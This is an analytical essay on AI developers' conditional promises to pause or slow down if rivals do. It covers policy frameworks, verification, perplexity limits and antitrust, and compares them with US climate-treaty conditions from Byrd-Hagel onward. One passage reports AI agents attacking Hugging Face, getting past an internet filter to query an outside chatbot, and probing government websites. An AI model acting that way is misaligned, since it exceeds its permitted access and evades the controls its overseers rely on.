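A better-designed exchange is possible. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that control over computing power can support international institutions. National rules could require risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centres are used, and an international agency could harmonise and monitor those rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises civilian technology to states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. A similar treaty for AI would offer chips to states that limit their AI development and accept inspection. But nobody can easily take the chips back if the buyer later cheats.

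Access to models is easier to withdraw than chips, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. But access is worth less to China than chips are, because Chinese companies' own models are only months behind. Access would be a stronger inducement to countries without frontier developers. An essay in Lawfare argues that a credible American plan to share AI's gains with poorer countries would give them an alternative to Chinese development programmes.

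One objection is that trying to stay ahead of China makes an agreement with it harder. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. A government that reads this has reason to suspect that an American proposal for mutual restraint is meant to preserve the American lead. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan in Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

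Supporters of the controls can reply that a chip shortage gives China more reason to bargain and American developers more time for safety. Both points are plausible, but the first holds only if China believes that restraint would lead to looser controls. A company that wants a universal rule and also lobbies for tighter controls should therefore say what China could do to have them eased. Without such terms, the controls may make a partial rule safer but a universal one less likely.

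### Who would have to agree

A universal rule needs the support of both the US and Chinese governments, and in September 2026 neither welcomed Amodei's plan. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said America had to keep its lead because "whoever wins AI, wins". China reportedly responded with the phrase "Cold War playbook". Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping but doesn't say when he used it, so it may well have come from state media.

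Relations improved a little within weeks. After Trump met Xi later that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of that term, though China's own statement called the talks an AI dialogue. Amodei welcomed the channel. Each government could use it to learn about the other's accidents, which would help if both would rather be careful than race. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build or gives inspectors access to a data centre.

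The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed at the end of September. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, so it covers the main American developers, including the two that had offered the fewest proposals. Amodei wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord has no legal force and sets no limit on speed, and no Chinese company signed it. It might still reassure developers that would hold back if others did, provided the outside audits showed that the others were keeping their word.

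These events make audits and hotlines look attainable and a binding agreement on pace look distant. The developers' condition may still be sincere. A company can be willing to slow down if China does and never have to, because the decision belongs to two governments it does not control. If each government had a one-in-three chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, the chance of both agreeing would be one in nine. In practice, each government's choice would make the other more likely to choose the same way.

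A developer can say what it would accept under a treaty before one exists. thezvi asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes about a slowdown as someone who would cooperate if others did, but even if China and everyone else agreed to a pause, that would remove only the first of his three objections to one.

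## Promises to slow down if rivals do

A developer can publish a conditional commitment, a promise to restrain itself if its rivals do too, without waiting for the US and Chinese governments. Anthropic published several in 2026, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that every frontier developer would promise not to cross.

### The parts of a conditional commitment

A complete conditional commitment specifies what event triggers it (such as a model reaching a dangerous capability), which rivals must also act, what evidence would show that they have, and what the company will then do. "We will pause if others do" specifies little beyond an action, so a company that makes this promise can always decide that the time to pause has not come or that an important rival has not joined.

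A sincere promise to pause if rivals do can have little chance of taking effect when the group is large and the standard of evidence is strict. Suppose a company will pause if all four of its rivals do, and each is 80% likely to, independently of the others. The chance that all four pause is 41%. If the company also wants strong proof from each rival, and a rival that has paused can supply it only half the time, the chance that the promise takes effect drops below 3%. A company can set a strict standard in good faith, to protect itself from cheats. But strictness makes a pause less likely, so a company that wants one should look for ways to make proof easier.

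If two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their word forever without pausing. In an assurance game, such promises help sustain joint restraint but cannot start it. Companies can avoid this problem by pausing on an agreed date, or by tying the pause to something none of them controls, such as an auditor's finding.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 lists three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

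| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
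| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment limits how much a company gives up, because a company that is three months ahead can stop waiting before its lead runs out. It also applies when a rival is least likely to take over the work, since none is close enough to do so.

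None of the three requires a delay if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, or if nobody can tell how careful that competitor is. This is probably the usual case, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic then goes ahead partly because rivals' models would pose the danger anyway, it has to publish how its safeguards compare with theirs, what good will come of continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, have to approve the report. These steps make going ahead more embarrassing but don't delay it.

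Before 2026, Anthropic's policy already depended on what rivals did, though less visibly. According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, the original version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also make the case to the US government for regulation.

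OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is closer to Anthropic's 2026 policy. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless everyone adopts them, and says that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. Neither document commits its company to pause if a rival does.

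A policy can start strict and loosen if rivals prove careless, or start loose and tighten if they prove careful. The two would lead to the same conduct if developers knew what their rivals were doing, but when they don't know, the starting point determines what they do. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic moved from the strict starting point to the loose one, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals are being careful. The change of starting point may therefore matter more than the wording of any single commitment.

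### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it partly by arguing that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. He has also said that such commitments were always supposed to work by leading to regulation, that he had discussed escape clauses from early on, and that the political will to slow AI had fallen well short of what he hoped for.

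Anthropic (2026) gave a further reason when it announced the change. Its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, active since May 2025, had been practical for one company to implement alone, but higher levels of safeguards might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

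That example does not quite support the argument. If nobody can yet build a safeguard, a rival's promise to build it too won't make it available. A company in that position needs time from its rivals and technical help from its government. The collective-action argument applies better to safeguards that a company could install today but thinks would put it too far behind if it installed them alone.

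Critics replied that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise. Some said that employees had called the policy binding on the company and that people had made career decisions based on it. Williams and Freund agree that many people took the pause commitment as binding, even though the escape clause made it conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

The 2026 commitments are no harder to change. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose an amendment, and the board can approve it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It could therefore drop its promise to match careful rivals on the very day that keeping it became a disadvantage. A rival deciding whether to slow down first should take that into account.

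Williams and Freund also worried about how the change would affect governments and other companies. A pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Governments will not react the same way if Anthropic only admits in a report that risks are unacceptably high. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by then, and some might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

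How much damage the withdrawal did depends on what rivals believed beforehand. In an assurance game where a company restrains itself only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, lowering that estimate from 60% to 40% makes the company race, while lowering it from 20% to 10% changes nothing. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If its competitors thought so too, the withdrawal did little damage.

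They first reacted rather negatively, but came to prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still thought the company could have added inexpensive unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argued that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since partly addressed that criticism by endorsing audits in Illinois and proposing federal and state laws that would let officials stop a model. But the laws it wants do not yet exist, and it has dropped its commitment to pause.

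### Pledges to pause together

In June 2026 Anthropic offered something closer to a joint pause. In a post reported by Quartz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals "at or near the frontier" did the same and others could verify it (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

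"We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's behaviour, not a promise. It is also unclear which other developers would have to slow down. Clark and Favaro wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries", which suggests that Chinese companies would have to join. Amodei estimates that those companies are 6 to 12 months behind, and the pledge leaves unclear whether that is "near the frontier". A handful of American companies could satisfy the condition among themselves if it is not, but the American and Chinese governments would probably have to agree first if it is.

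Clark and Favaro acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but the pledge left all three open. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because telling investors that a company may stop developing its main product is unlikely to raise the share price, though telling them that the product is about to start improving itself might.

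Chief executives became more willing to discuss coordination in September. Altman told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside on safety, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI followed Anthropic without a treaty or a law, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" predicts.

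Amodei's own position on a pause is harder to reconcile with the June pledge. Anthropic had said it expected to pause if others did, but in November he called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. A short pause to deal with a particular danger may be compatible with both statements. Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on other developers stopping too, so it conflicts with the reasoning of the 2026 policy that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. It would also take effect only if Anthropic changed its mind, and thezvi saw no explanation of how the company would find out that it was wrong.

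On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that could be stated as a number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he reported the company's scores for log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and strong abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared once scores fell below 0.8. He expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the passage where Pachocki suggests that developers commit to not crossing a common limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

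The most complete design, described by Felstead, comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers outside the companies. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and the other developers, once notified, would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the danger and resume work when their models met a safety threshold they had defined in advance. No developer would have to volunteer to stop first, because a failed test would start the pause for everyone.

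| Proposal | Trigger | Who must match | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, careful competitors | A highly capable model | Every competitor that has one or soon will | "Strong evidence", which Anthropic judges | Match their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic's June pledge | Not stated | Developers at or near the frontier | Verification, method not stated | Slow down or pause temporarily |
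| Pachocki's common limits | A perplexity score, not yet chosen | Frontier developers | Perplexity and other measurements | Do not go further until monitoring improves |
| Alaga and Schuett's scheme | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Developers of similar models | Results of shared tests | Pause, investigate, resume at a safety threshold |

### What developers did alone

Companies have also slowed down without asking anyone to match them. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was poor. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff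 to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic is adopting alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept for all developers.

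That gap looks reasonable in a simple model. Suppose the safety value of waiting an extra day falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at day 90. If a company that waits alone loses ground worth 0.84 a day, it should stop waiting after about 14 days. If a law makes its rivals wait too and the loss falls to 0.2 a day, it should prefer to wait 72 days. The numbers are invented to fit, but they illustrate how a company can sincerely want a much longer wait than it adopts.

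The gap has other possible explanations. A shared waiting period slows the company in second place as much as the leader, so a leader might favor one for commercial reasons. Amodei also described the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, which would shrink the gap without any law.

OpenAI paused training in 2026 in response to incidents involving its own agents, without waiting for Anthropic, Google or anyone in China. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation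 and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had done real competitive harm, and used this to argue for shared standards. The harm is plausible but hard to separate from the harm done by the incidents themselves, because a company whose agents keep escaping would have to stop and repair its controls even if it had no competitors.

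Anthropic's six-week delay is a clearer case, because no incident forced it, though outsiders have trouble judging how much it set the company back. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it kept selling new models while the next training run waited. WPXI reported that its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't measure investors' opinion of the delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page hostile to Amodei's proposals. If the delay does set Anthropic back, the effect will show up in 2027, when the postponed model is late.

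In these cases, two of the leading American companies slowed down within four months while their rivals carried on, and both stayed at or near the front. That refutes the strong claim that no developer can slow down alone without losing the race. It fits a weaker claim, that a company can slow down alone for weeks but not for the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The cases also suggest a rough test for partial rules, which is whether a duty would set a developer back more than the delays it has chosen for itself. If it would not, the duty is unlikely to make the developer lose the race, whoever else is bound.

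### Checking that a rival has stopped

Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The best independent evidence of a delay is the company's share prospectus of 26 October, which already mentioned one of "more than a month". Because a company risks legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, but a competitor considering its own pause would want better proof.

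Long training runs should be easier to police than short breaches. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each month of noticing a breach. A secret four-month training run would escape detection 24% of the time, while a breach lasting half a month would escape 84% of the time. Large runs also use many chips and a lot of power, which inspectors can look for. The 14-day rule is much harder to check, because compliance depends on what staff ask a model to do. Anthropic exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety.

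Embedded evaluators are the main proposed remedy. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that even in reports running to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside the company could see what the company had left out. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's researchers later reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is the sort of fact rivals would need to know before agreeing to slow down together.

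According to thezvi, however, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access that the term "employee-like" implied. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, and full access turned out to be expensive and annoying. Evaluators could still report whether a training run had started without revealing how it worked. This would require less access and would be enough to verify a pause.

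Pachocki's perplexity score is another remedy, since companies could compare one number without exchanging secrets. He wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the urgent need for shared standards outweighed this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thanked OpenAI for publishing the scores anyway. He also quoted a METR staff member who thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

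Davidmanheim pointed out that the score depends partly on how a model splits text into pieces called tokens. Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 960. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, they score 0.80 and 0.60 per token. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Companies could fix this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead. Perplexity would still not measure abilities that a model gains after pretraining.

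Others doubted the measure too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores were not directly comparable. Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's wider proposal for limits was unfinished, calling it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot" in a post quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

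### When competitors may not agree

Antitrust law could make a joint pause illegal even if everyone could verify it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

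The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, so Anthropic's six weeks raised no problem. A formal contract to pause together would be the riskiest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also prove that an agreement exists.

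A court might not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by a failed safety test, since the potential victims are mostly people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials don't.

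Even a published conditional promise carries a little antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude, over its chief executive's remarks on a conference call with investors. That case concerned prices, and regulators seem unlikely to treat a safety pledge the same way. Still, the more exactly a company states what it will do if named competitors follow, the more its pledge looks like an offer to collude.

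Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause. The two agencies had already opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance would help, though it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. He opposes a general exemption, which AI companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion, and wants a narrow one with conditions.

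He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that makes developers stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He saw no sign of such a law in June. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, and Amodei's November principles would go further. Developers that want to slow down but fear an antitrust suit can lobby together for a law that requires all of them to do so, since the Supreme Court has long held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly petitioning the government.

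## Climate action made conditional on rival nations, from Byrd-Hagel onward

On 25 July 1997 the US Senate set two conditions for joining a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Governments planned to finish the treaty that December in Kyoto, Japan, and had already agreed that its new limits would apply only to developed countries. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) shows 95 votes for the conditions and none against, with five senators not voting. Over the next three decades China and other developing countries took on more and more commitments, which makes it possible to check whether the people who had demanded those commitments became more willing to accept limits themselves.

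### Two conditions and several motives

The Byrd-Hagel Resolution is named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate resolved that the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that put new limits on developed countries without also binding developing countries to "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 105-54*, both conditions applied to any later agreement as well as to Kyoto. The resolution had no legal force, but a president could not easily ignore it because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

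Many senators argued in the debate, recorded in *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), that emissions limits would push industry to countries outside the treaty. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy, which found that limits on six heavy industries would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to those countries. He also expected China to become the world's largest emitter by 2015. China did so in about 2006, so if anything he understated the problem.

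Senators could all vote for the first condition partly because they interpreted it differently. Byrd believed that people were warming the planet and wanted action at once. He said he was "not out to kill the treaty", though he would help to kill one that exempted developing countries. His version of the condition was fairly easy to meet, because poorer countries' commitments would have to be binding from the start but could be modest and vary with each country's level of development. Mitch McConnell, a Republican from Kentucky, another coal state, wanted every nation to accept the same emission levels and timetables. China would then have had to accept the same limits as the United States, which emitted about seven times as much per person.

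Other senators backed the resolution for different reasons. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to protect American jobs. Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington state, wanted a treaty and thought the resolution would strengthen the negotiators' position. Hagel called the need for any treaty "questionable". Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, called the condition "not sufficient" and presumed that many supporters of the resolution thought the United States should never accept legally binding limits. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who also backed the resolution, said that some of its sponsors wanted no treaty at all.

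The second condition was vaguer, because the resolution put no figure on serious harm. Kerry asked Byrd about emissions trading, which would let American companies pay for cheap cuts abroad instead of expensive ones at home. Byrd thought trading could lower the cost and might attract developing countries too. Hagel opposed trading in any form, and worried about a UN bureaucracy with the power to inspect and fine American companies. His worry may have been genuine, but anyone who wanted a treaty to meet the second condition had good reason to want trading in it.

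The 95 votes therefore came from both conditional cooperators and unconditional opponents, and the vote itself did nothing to separate them.

### The campaign against a treaty that was "not global"

The Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers set up in 1989, was the largest American industry group opposed to limits on emissions. On average, electricity, coal, steel and rail interests made up almost half its members. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) found that by 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments that it repeated for years: that the science was uncertain, that cuts would cost too much, and that developing countries had to take part.

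The coalition's record before 1997 shows how much weight it gave to the third argument. In 1992 it urged the Senate to approve the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which nearly every country joined and which contained no binding cuts. In 1993 it lobbied for President Clinton's national climate plan to rely on voluntary measures, and the plan did. The convention was worldwide and the plan covered only the United States, but the coalition accepted both because neither forced anyone to cut emissions. It fought Kyoto, which would force cuts, so its position depended on whether a measure was binding rather than on how many countries it covered.

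None of these was a binding treaty that covered everyone, so they don't show how the coalition would have responded to one. Its mission statement, quoted in DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, suggests it would have opposed a universal climate treaty as firmly as a partial one. According to the statement, the science did not justify action aimed solely at reducing greenhouse gases, and the coalition would support only cuts that made sense for other reasons. According to Brulle, the coalition's own scientists had advised it in December 1995 that virtually all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false.

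The coalition worked with Byrd and Hagel to gather votes. That September it launched an advertising campaign with trade associations, on the theme "It's not global and it won't work". The campaign cost $13 million, more than the $8.3 million the coalition recorded spending in its entire existence. In one television advert, a giant pair of scissors cut China out of a world map. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported a poll in which only 6% of people remembered the adverts, and two-thirds of those said the adverts had not influenced them. The coalition's chief executive, William O'Keefe, nevertheless thought the campaign had been very successful in turning the public against Kyoto.

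Oil companies also took their case to the countries that the treaty would exempt. Lee Raymond, the head of Exxon, spoke in Beijing that October. Raymond (1997), in *Energy*, pointed out that most proposals left out China and Indonesia, and cited the Senate's 95-0 vote. He said he hoped that Asian governments would "work with us to resist policies that could strangle economic growth". The Senate was refusing to act without these governments, so if they took Raymond's advice, its first condition would not be met.

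The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the treaty, described the tactic openly in *Seizing the High Ground*. By making American ratification depend on developing countries, it wrote, "we can kill the agreement and put the onus on China, India, or Mexico". But the institute thought this might be too clever, because anyone who demands that all countries cut emissions has conceded that warming is a serious threat and that governments should act together to stop it. It advised opponents to argue instead that the treaty was a bad idea in itself. That advice makes sense for people who would oppose the treaty on any terms, because if they had objected only to China's absence, they would have no argument left if China ever agreed.

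### Kyoto signed, shelved and rejected

The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries as a group to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012, and put no new limits on developing countries. It therefore failed the Senate's first test on any reading, including Byrd's. The Clinton administration supported the treaty and signed it on 12 November 1998. But it adopted the opponents' condition, saying it would not ask the Senate to ratify the treaty until important developing countries participated meaningfully.

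That same week, Argentina and Kazakhstan said at talks in Buenos Aires that they would take on their own targets. Both were small emitters, and their offers did not change the Senate's view. The administration had hoped that emissions trading would bring in other countries, but it did not. Meanwhile the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign, but an official Brulle interviewed said "the appetite just wasn't there for it". Most member companies thought the resolution and a Republican Senate were enough to stop ratification.

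President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in a letter of 13 March 2001 to Hagel and three other Republican senators. His objections matched the two conditions of 1997. He wrote that the protocol "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. In the same letter he withdrew a campaign promise to make American power plants cut their carbon dioxide, citing electricity prices and gaps in the science rather than China's exemption. A briefing note for a White House meeting with the coalition that June credited the coalition's members with influencing Bush's decision on Kyoto.

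If the main problem had been which countries were covered, Bush could have proposed a treaty he found acceptable and asked China to join it. Instead, he proposed a voluntary American goal of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18% in ten years. If the economy grew by 3% a year, it would be 34% larger by then, and total emissions would be about 10% higher even if the country met the goal.

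Byrd, by contrast, joined Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, in June 2001 to introduce a bill for a national strategy to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. In June 2010, weeks before he died, Byrd voted against blocking the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating those gases, even though its rules could bind American companies alone.

### Canada leaves

Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels. Nine years later its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States or China.

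Those countries were also absent when Canada ratified, 21 months after Bush's letter, so their absence cannot explain why Canada changed its mind. But the Conservatives, who were much less keen on Kyoto, had taken office in 2006, and Canada's emissions had risen to about 17% above the 1990 level. Kent estimated that meeting the target would cost C$14 billion.

The condition was also closer than ever to being met. The day before Kent's announcement, governments meeting in Durban had agreed to negotiate, by 2015, a new deal that would apply to all countries. Canada supported those negotiations, and Kent could reasonably say that they made Kyoto obsolete. But they did not require Canada to leave Kyoto early, and leaving freed it from a target it was about to miss.

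Canada's Conservatives later accepted the Paris Agreement, a worldwide deal whose targets were not binding, but they continued to oppose a national carbon price. In October 2016, while in opposition, most of them voted against ratifying the agreement, in a debate that the government had used to announce the carbon price. In June 2017, all but one of the Conservatives who voted backed a motion reaffirming Canada's support for the agreement.

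### China makes promises

Before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, China made its first international promise about its emissions, offering to cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40–45% by 2020. Its emissions could still grow under that promise, as long as its economy grew faster. Opponents continued to apply the conditions of the 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution, and the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* cited both.

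In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced climate targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop growing by around 2030, and by then a fifth of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels. These targets came close to the commitments Byrd had asked for in 1997, which were to suit each country's stage of development, but they were not legally binding.

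McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, objected that the plan required China to do nothing for 16 years. That was wrong, because China could not reach its energy target without building a huge number of nuclear, wind and solar plants long before 2030. But his objection was consistent with his demand since 1997 for the same levels and timetables for everyone, as China had agreed to neither. Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma, another sponsor of the 1997 resolution, said China's promise was not believable. This was a fairer point, since China would face no penalty for breaking its promise.

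Both men also opposed limits at home, whatever other countries did. In 2003 Inhofe had suggested that man-made global warming might be a hoax, which would make China's participation irrelevant. In March 2015 McConnell publicly advised foreign governments to be cautious about making a climate deal with the United States, because Obama's limits on power plants might not survive. A senator who wanted other countries to act had little reason to give them that warning. That November, after more than 180 countries had submitted plans, the Senate voted 52 to 46 to overturn the power plant limits.

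### Paris and the American withdrawals

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 requires every country to submit a target for its emissions, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years. It does not require any country to meet its target, partly because American negotiators wanted an agreement that Obama could join on his own authority. Binding targets would not have won the two-thirds vote they needed in the Senate. In the final hours of the talks, the Americans insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a clause about developed countries' targets.

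Paris therefore met the first condition in an unexpected way, by giving China and the United States the same legal duties but requiring neither to cut its emissions. Opponents could now complain that China's promise was not binding, although their own resistance to binding targets had helped cause this. Some also objected that Obama should have submitted the agreement to the Senate, which is a reasonable constitutional argument but is unrelated to what other countries do.

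Two prominent opponents of Kyoto changed their position. In a Time essay shortly before the Paris conference, Hagel urged Congress not to block a deal, but to send observers and examine other countries' plans. Raymond's company, now ExxonMobil, asked the Trump administration in 2017 to stay in the Paris agreement, noting that it included promises from both developed and developing countries. Both acted as conditional cooperators would. The evidence is weaker for ExxonMobil, because the agreement imposed no limits on oil producers and supporting it required little of the company.

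President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained that China could increase its emissions for 13 years while Americans could not, and in a single sentence he called the agreement "non-binding" and its burdens "draconian". He offered to rejoin on terms fair to the United States but never specified them, so no other country could try to meet them. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later.

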